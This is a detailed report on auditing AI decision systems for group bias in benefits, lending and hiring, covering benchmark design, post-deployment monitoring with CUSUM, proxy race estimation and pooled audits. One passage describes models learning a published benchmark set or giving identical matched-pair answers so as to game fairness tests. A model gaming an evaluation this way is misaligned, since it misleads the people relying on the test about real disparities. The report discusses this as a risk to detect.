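The 65% figure is weak evidence of how often bias occurs in ordinary use, because the search kept questions that had already provoked it in other models. Automatic search is better for finding weak points and replacing leaked cases than for estimating a gap. The refusal penalty is also wrong for allocation decisions, where an unanswered application can itself be the harm.

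### A worked example: food assistance in one state

Suppose a state wants to test systems that decide SNAP applications. Each system receives the application, documents and interview notes, and must return a decision, a monthly amount and the rule behind any refusal.

The state starts by drawing cases from its own quality-control files, which include the ineligible households missing from the public data. It also needs cases of refused applicants, which reviewers check separately using the form in FNS's *Agency Information Collection Activities*. Public appeal rulings could supply more refusals. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) used California's register, which records the agency's reason for its decision and the result of each appeal. People who appeal are not typical of everyone refused, so their cases suit the matched-pair part of the benchmark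 better.

The benchmark needs two reference answers for each household. Two auditors work out how much the household should receive according to the file, and a program checks the arithmetic. They also record the correct amount after a new interview. A system that reads only the file shouldn't lose marks for missing a job the family never mentioned. But if the file-based and interview-based amounts differ more often for one group, the application form may not be capturing that group's circumstances.

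*Numbers.* The state compares Black, Hispanic and Asian households with white ones, at 80% power and with a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. The usual sample-size formula then gives roughly these figures:

| Part | Cases | Gap it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible households | 1,400 per group, 5,600 in all | Wrongful refusals of 8% against 5% |
| Ineligible households | 600 per group, 2,400 in all | Wrongful approvals of 10% against 5% |
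| Matched pairs | 1,050 of these 8,000 cases, in 14 versions each | 2 points, if the cue changes 4% of decisions |

The 14 versions consist of four sets of names, four stated races, three ways of writing and three controls. If errors in the monthly amount have a standard deviation of $80, the 1,400 eligible households per group are also enough to detect an average difference of about $10 a month.

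The state has to sample small groups more heavily and then weight the results, because a random sample would include too few people from those groups. Asian people, for example, make up only about 4% of SNAP participants, according to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, which would be around 220 of 5,600 eligible households. FRAC also reports that 17% of participants are listed as "race unknown", so the state should show their results separately instead of dropping them. The state also needs to check its weights. USDA's *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households* (2026) had to be reissued in August after corrections to the sampling weights.

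One state probably can't check 8,000 cases in a year. A state that compares only its two largest groups needs about 1,050 eligible households from each. Comparing combinations of race and sex takes more households in total. The full design has eight such groups with 700 eligible households in each, enough to detect a gap of about four points in a single planned comparison.

*Scoring.* The benchmark should report refusals of eligible people by group. The state should not rely on its official payment error rate. That rate counts dollars overpaid or underpaid to households that receive benefits, so a wrongful refusal doesn't raise it. Chohlas-Wood notes that from October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of their benefit costs. A system that refuses more eligible people could appear to save the state money.

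### Developers will train on it

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on its cases, deliberately or by accident. Bhargava and colleagues caution against optimising a model for a fixed set of scenarios. Benchmark designers can hide some cases, as Gosciak and colleagues do with 270 questions that researchers can request separately. If a system scores 90% on published cases and 75% on hidden ones of the same difficulty, it has probably learned the published set.

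Outsiders can't find mistakes in hidden cases. Xiao and Cai could trace the errors they found because the benchmarks' materials were open. The state in the example could publish a quarter of its hidden cases each year, after removing identifying details, and replace them with new ones under the current rules. Running the same system on the old and new sets would show whether the test had become harder. Independent reviewers could check the cases that remain hidden.

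Matched pairs are easier to game than the outcome part, because a model can learn to give identical answers whenever two files look alike. To do well on the outcome part, it has to apply the eligibility rules correctly to thousands of varied households.

### No benchmark captures a particular deployed system

A model's benchmark score leaves out the agency's prompt and documents, and the staff who use the answers. Gosciak and colleagues measured how much the staff can matter in an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers without help answered 49% of questions about SNAP correctly. Those who saw suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate averaged only 76%, because they often rejected correct advice. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds.

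If caseworkers overrule the tool more often for some clients than for others, they can create a gap in outcomes that no test of the model would find. This is a good argument against buying a system based only on its benchmark score, but a weaker argument against having a benchmark. The agency can run the benchmark cases through its complete system, with its own prompt and documents, and ask caseworkers to decide a few hundred of them with the tool's help. Comparing the two sets of results would show whether a gap comes from the software or from how people use it.

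## Monitoring a system after deployment

A test before launch uses old applications, and its results affect nobody. Once a system is in use, different people may apply, staff may overrule it more or less often than they did in the test, and the vendor may replace the model. Monitoring means repeating the measurements on live decisions for as long as the system runs.

In Amsterdam, a system called Smart Check produced sharply different results in live use than in a careful test. The city built the system, which was not a language model, to select welfare applications for investigation. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

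Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city then gave some training cases more weight and others less, and the gap by nationality nearly disappeared. In the Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

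In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before, although the city had built it to send fewer. Lighthouse Reports attributed the extra flags to the training data, in which problem cases were far more common than among real applicants, but could not explain why the bias reversed.

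The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam is milder. The city describes the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias as inconclusive. The small sample may explain why it was inconclusive. Suppose the pilot had 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the women and 12.3% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women. The gap would be 2.7 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7 points, so it could easily be chance. The pilot therefore doesn't prove that the corrected model was biased against women, but it also gave the city no evidence that the correction had worked.

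### Staff who follow or overrule the model

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose between equally qualified men of different races for 16 jobs, with recommendations from a simulated language model. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral AI (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). When the AI was biased, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time (*BiasLab*, 2026).

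Judges seem much less likely to follow recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in American courts, where most of the scores come from conventional statistics. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time. But their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no score, so they would probably have made many of the matching decisions anyway.

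It is not surprising that the participants and the judges responded differently. The participants were choosing between equally good candidates and had no reason to reject the recommendation, while a judge has a full case file and years of practice. A benefits referee with a heavy caseload and a well-written draft could behave like either group, and only records of the referee's decisions can show which.

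Overruling a model can also create disparities between groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a sentencing study in which judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. They consider this pattern a possible sign of bias, though the judges may also have responded to facts that the score left out. In another study, some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it and others did worse. An institution should therefore count overrides in each direction, by group and by reviewer, and re-check a sample of them.

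### Why each update needs a new test

The best evidence for retesting after an update comes from hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 matched pairs of applications for real entry-level job adverts, with a typically Black name on one version and a typically white name on the other. They asked the models whether to call each candidate for a phone interview.

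The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, called back white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. (Two of the nine results would not survive a correction for testing fourteen models.)

| OpenAI model | Release | Racial gap in callbacks | Gender gap in callbacks |
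|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points for white names | 1.92 points for men |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points for Black names | Favours women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |

An employer who switched from the first model to the second halfway through a year would replace a gap against Black applicants with a smaller one against white applicants. The average gap for the year would be about 0.8 points against Black applicants, which is not the gap for either model. Gaps should therefore be calculated separately for each version.

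Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in the later stages of model training. That is plausible, but only one of the fourteen models dates from before 2024, so the "reversal between generations" depends on a single old model. The result also doesn't predict results in lending. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names in this audit, yet it denied far more mortgage applications from minority neighbourhoods in the test by Agarwal and colleagues.

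A lender can ask its vendor to keep the model version fixed, and can rerun its matched pairs on a new version before accepting it. The lender needs a different check for changes in its applicants, because matched pairs built from last year's files will not show that this year's applicants are younger or have more irregular incomes.

### What to log

Nobody can reconstruct a disparity later without a record of what the model recommended and what staff did with the recommendation. The lack of such records was part of Massachusetts's case against Earnest, a student loan company. The state's Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement on July 10, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Its models were not language models. The one for refinancing student loans began as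 a scorecard with variables and weights that people had chosen.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that until 2018 underwriters could overrule the company's model on both approval and price, with no written policy on when to do so and no practice of recording it. Some allegedly gave better terms to people with jobs at top law firms. The state also alleged that Earnest then designed another model partly to replicate the underwriters' decisions, and never tested its models for disparate impact.

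One input to Earnest's assessment of applicants was the average default rate of former students from the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. When staff refused someone for a reason missing from a drop-down menu, they picked another from the menu, so some refusal letters gave the wrong reason.

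The settlement requires Earnest to keep, for each application, the inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used it, the decision, the price and any later missed payments. Earnest must keep records of its underwriting decisions for four years. For a language model, the log also needs:

- the exact model version, prompt and settings;
- the documents the system retrieved;
- the full answer, including refusals to answer and failed attempts;
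- the reviewer's decision, and a reason for any change to the model's recommendation.

Such a log contains a lot of private information, so the institution should limit who can read it and keep any data on race or sex in a separate file.

### From application to appeal

Approval rates cover only one stage of a case, and a gap can open at any of them.

| Stage | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
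| Enquiry | Share who start an application after using the chatbot |
| Application | Share who finish it; requests for extra documents |
| Recommendation | Favourable recommendations; missing answers |
| Human review | Overrides in each direction |
| Decision | Approvals, amounts or prices, reasons, waiting time |
| Appeal | Share who appeal, share who win, time to a ruling |
| Afterwards | Repayment, eviction or loss of the benefit |

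Appeals data are particularly easy to misread. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 40 people in each of two groups. Thirty people in group A and ten in group B appeal, and all of them win. The office made the same number of mistakes about each group, but an analyst who measures mistakes by successful appeals will conclude that it made three times as many about group A. The people who did not appeal, 10 in group A and 30 in group B, never got their money.

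An office can have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. It also helps to find out why people did not appeal, since the refusal letter may have been unclear. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

### How long a small agency has to wait

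Suppose a small agency decides 400 cases a month, 300 from group A and 100 from group B. The system refuses 10% of group A and 12% of group B, and the two groups are equally eligible. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of months needed is:

months = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 27

In that time, the gap would cost about 54 people in group B an approval. Larger gaps appear much sooner:

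| Refusals, group A | Refusals, group B | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 27 |
| 10% | 13% | 13 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 |
| 10% | 20% | 2 |

If the agency changes its model every year, it will never collect 27 months of data on one version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for groups too small to provide evidence of a gap. An agency in that position should report the smallest gap it could have found.

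Monthly testing can raise false alarms and still miss real disparities. If an agency runs a separate test on each month's cases at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The measured gap between groups will also swing by up to about seven points either way by chance, so a real gap of two points will rarely stand out.

A better method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small monthly excesses instead of judging each month alone. The agency subtracts an allowance from each month's gap and adds the rest to a running total, which never falls below zero:

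new total = max(0, old total + this month's gap − allowance)

To detect a two-point gap, the usual allowance is one point, half the gap. Suppose the monthly gaps against group B are 5, −2, 4, 6, 3 and 4 points. Subtracting the allowance from each month's gap and adding up the results gives running totals of 4, 1, 4, 9, 11 and 14. An alarm set at 12 goes off in the sixth month, although no single month was unusual.

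With this agency's numbers, an alarm set at 12 would go off by mistake about once every five years. It would detect a real two-point gap after about ten months on average, though sometimes much later. It is faster than the 27-month test partly because it raises false alarms more often. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies CUSUM to medical risk models, reports both the time between false alarms and the detection delay. Any institution setting an alarm should report both.

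Software for monitoring deployed models for disparate impact is still fairly new. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), two popular open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model only at one point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures on each new batch of live data, but judges each batch separately. *FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that plots fairness measures as decisions come in.

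Even the best alarm is slow for a small agency, so the agency should combine live monitoring with matched-pair tests. A matched-pair test needs far fewer cases, so the agency can run one in a day and repeat it at every update. It can then use live monitoring to look for larger gaps and for gaps that come from the files or the staff.

### When to investigate, and who can stop the system

Earnest's settlement requires it to test its underwriting models every year and after certain events, such as a new or updated model, credible complaints from employees, or changes in regulatory guidance. For a language model, it is also sensible to test after a new prompt, a CUSUM alarm, a sudden change in overrides, or a rise in unanswered applications from one group.

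Some alarms do not require a change to the system. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose choosing among four responses: reduce the gap, collect more data, keep watching, or do nothing for now. The choice depends on the size of the gap, how certain it is, how many people the data cover and what is at stake. In their simulations, this method cut the average cost of decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. That figure depends on the costs they assigned to false alarms and missed bias, which an agency would have to set for itself.

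Waiting for certainty can also harm people. If an early result suggests a large gap between groups in evictions or lost benefits, the agency can send the affected cases to staff while it collects more data.

Someone must have the authority to switch the system off, preferably a named official whose budget doesn't depend on it. In Amsterdam, the project's manager wanted about 12 more months to refine Smart Check. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

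After the decision, caseworkers went back to flagging applications themselves. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. One of Smart Check's data scientists objected that returning to this process was also a choice, and he has a point. An institution should measure its existing process before it launches a new system, so that it knows what it would return to if it stopped the system. Few institutions do this, and Amsterdam deserves credit for doing it.

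### Estimating race from a name and address

All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders mostly rely on proxy analysis, usually Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Researchers developed BISG to study inequality in health care, and the CFPB published an assessment of its own use of the method in 2014.

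*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the calculation. For each race, the analyst multiplies two numbers:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race, and the second is the share of people of that race who live in that place. The symbol ∝ means the analyst then scales the results to add up to 100%.

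Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 for Black and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for white. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.004), or 82%. A later version of the method also uses first names.

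The BISG formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This isn't quite true, and the resulting errors are systematic. *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records, and research showing that BISG often misclassifies members of minorities in wealthy neighbourhoods as white. It adds that such errors have distorted measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

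BISG can also misclassify women who take the surname of a husband of a different race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias is the product of three quantities. Suppose 20% of the women in a group have such a surname, BISG is 50 percentage points less likely to assign them to their own group, and their approval rate differs from that of other women in the group by 5 percentage points. The bias is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 5, or half a percentage point, which is small but does not shrink as the sample grows.

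How an analyst uses the estimated probabilities of race also matters. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If the estimates are accurate on average, it approves 64 of 100 applicants with an estimated 80% chance of being Black, and 76 of 100 with an estimated 20% chance.

- *Assigning everyone to their likelier race* gives approval rates of 64% and 76%, a gap of 12 points.
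- *Counting each person partly in both groups*, in proportion to the probabilities, gives 66.4% and 73.6%, a gap of 7.2 points.
- *Solving for the two unknown rates* recovers the truth. If b is the rate for Black applicants and w the rate for white ones, then 0.8b + 0.2w = 64% and 0.2b + 0.8w = 76%, so b is 60% and w is 80%.

Newer methods, such as BIRDiE, correct for this kind of bias more generally. But the correction in this example works only if, among people of the same race, decisions are unrelated to the estimated race probabilities. If richer Black applicants are more likely to get loans and also have higher BISG probabilities of being white, the corrected estimate will still be wrong.

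Language models make disparity estimates based on BISG less reliable. Several audits found that models respond to names, which BISG also uses to estimate who is Black. If a model penalises only people with distinctively Black surnames, BISG will identify those same people as Black, and the corrected estimate will overstate the gap for Black applicants as a whole. A lender can check for this by removing names from the files and rerunning the model.

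BISG also needs tables of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that few countries have them and proposes a version that works from simpler lists of names. BISG's six broad categories can hide differences within each group, and it provides no information about disability or religion.

### Asking applicants, or letting someone else hold the data

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
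| Estimate from name and address | Covers nearly everyone, without asking | Errors vary with race, wealth and marriage |
| Voluntary reporting | Accurate for those who answer | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Third party holds the data | The institution never sees individuals' race | Slow, and each side has to trust the other |

Asking people to state their race is more accurate for each person than estimating it, but missing answers can hide a gap between groups. Suppose an agency refuses 10% of group A and 15% of group B. Everyone in group A states their race, but only half of group B does, and the agency refuses 10% of that half and 20% of the rest. The published figures would then show a 10% refusal rate for both groups. The agency should therefore also report outcomes for people who didn't answer, and compare the estimated race of those people with the estimated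 race of people who did.

Applicants may also fear that the answer will count against them. Asking on a separate form after the decision should help, though people who have just been refused may be less willing to answer.

Under third-party holding, a statistics office or university keeps the demographic records. The institution making the decisions sends it case numbers and decisions, and receives only totals for each group. In a similar arrangement in Amsterdam, the city kept the records and outside reporters received the totals. Data protection law prevented the city from giving the reporters individual records, so it ran their tests itself. Lighthouse Reports thinks this could be a model for other audits, but the work took a long time, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The reporters also had to trust the numbers they received.

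For a large lender, the most practical arrangement is probably to use BISG for everyone and measure its errors against voluntary answers about race and ethnicity from a sample of applicants. But Black and colleagues found that lenders have an incentive not to collect these answers, even though they have the option, because regulators accept BISG.

### How American lenders monitor their models

The 35 people in the interview study by Black and colleagues described monitoring that is more established than in most industries. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law said the lender had a unit for this work. Many firms first rate each model by risk. Models that approve people or set prices get a full disparate impact analysis, and those that affect customers less directly get a lighter check. This saves effort, but a firm could underrate the risk of a language model that only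 summarises files, because its effect on customers seems indirect even when the loan officer reads only its summaries.

Staff then review the model's inputs. Some firms keep lists of green variables (clearly connected to credit), yellow variables (needing more analysis) and red variables (forbidden). This method works well for a scorecard with 30 inputs but less well for a language model reading a letter. A letter can contain any fact, so the firm has to test how the model responds to what people write.

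Firms' testing practices vary widely. Some firms calculate adverse impact ratios. One compared each group's predicted defaults with its past defaults, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the difference between groups. This method accepts any unfairness that contributed to the past figures. Another firm often skipped the statistical tests for models built from ordinary credit data, because its staff weren't sure what they would change in response to the results. Most testing covered only race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics.

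Most of those interviewed agreed that firms monitor their models because of legal and regulatory risk. US financial regulators can examine a lender's books and models without waiting for a complaint, a power known as supervision. In employment, the EEOC mostly responds to complaints. One lawyer said that lenders worry more about regulators than about lawsuits "because we go through fair lending exams all the time", and that without the legal risk, the firm would not review its models for discrimination.

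### What the loss of supervision may mean

Regulatory pressure on firms to test has weakened. Even before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB wrote in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues think the memo essentially ended the agency's review of possible disparate impact. If the people they interviewed are right about why their employers test, many firms will test less, and fewer outsiders will know about it.

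Defenders of supervision argue that examiners can find problems no applicant could. A person refused a loan can't see how the lender treated everyone else, so a system that depends on complaints will miss most statistical gaps. Examiners can also ask a firm to fix a problem before it becomes a court case.

Critics of the examination system also have good arguments, some of them from the same interviews. Examinations are confidential, so researchers can't learn which methods work. Because expectations were vague, some firms wrote long justifications for a gap instead of looking for a fairer model. Old methods also stayed in use because firms feared departing from what examiners had accepted. The system depended on officials' discretion, so a new administration could end much of it with a memo. The CFPB's worry about racial balancing is another objection.

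Supervision seems to have been effective at making firms test, but much less effective at making them test well. The evidence is limited because Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from a small lender or a state regulator, and they finished before the latest changes. Nobody seems to have measured yet whether lenders have cut back on testing.

State authorities could take over some of the monitoring. The Earnest settlement was based on Massachusetts consumer protection law as well as federal credit law, and it requires annual reports to the Attorney General for three years after the first one. But it binds only one company, and it followed an investigation into practices that went back to 2014. Regular examinations might have revealed years earlier that override records were missing.

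### Audits shared among several auditors

A small agency that needs 27 months to detect a two-point gap in approval rates could detect it in about three months by pooling its data with nine other agencies of the same size that use the same system. The agencies don't need to share applicants' files, because each sends only four numbers, the applicants and approvals for each of the two groups. They should also publish their separate figures, because a gap in the combined figures can arise simply because more of one group lives where the rules are stricter.

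Biswas and colleagues studied outside auditors who each test a model on their own private cases and then pool the counts. Pooling creates a new risk, because an auditor secretly working for the vendor can submit invented numbers. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors and a true gap of 23 percentage points, adding two dishonest auditors was enough to make the model look fair. Adding a third reversed the estimated gap, making the disadvantaged group appear favoured.

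Discarding unusual results doesn't solve this, because an honest auditor may have unusual cases. An auditor that works with a single immigrant community will get different numbers from other auditors, and its data are especially valuable.

The researchers' system, Auditopus, instead compares each auditor's own results across rounds. In every round, each auditor tests the model on the same number of cases and sends its counts to some of the others. An honest auditor draws its cases from the same collection each time, so its results stay fairly steady. A dishonest one has to keep adjusting its numbers to cancel out what the honest auditors report, and the system gives less weight to auditors whose results shift in this way.

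Across two datasets, the defence reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, the system never passed a model with a moderate or large gap as fair. Models close to the limit were harder to judge because a small distortion can change the verdict.

These results come from simulations, one of which used online comments, and no group of agencies appears to have tried the method on real decisions. The method assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, which is doubtful if one vendor pays them all. It also assumes that the vendor can't tell audit questions from ordinary ones, so the auditors would need realistic cases. Because the auditors question the model directly, they would miss any gap that agency staff create when they review its recommendations.
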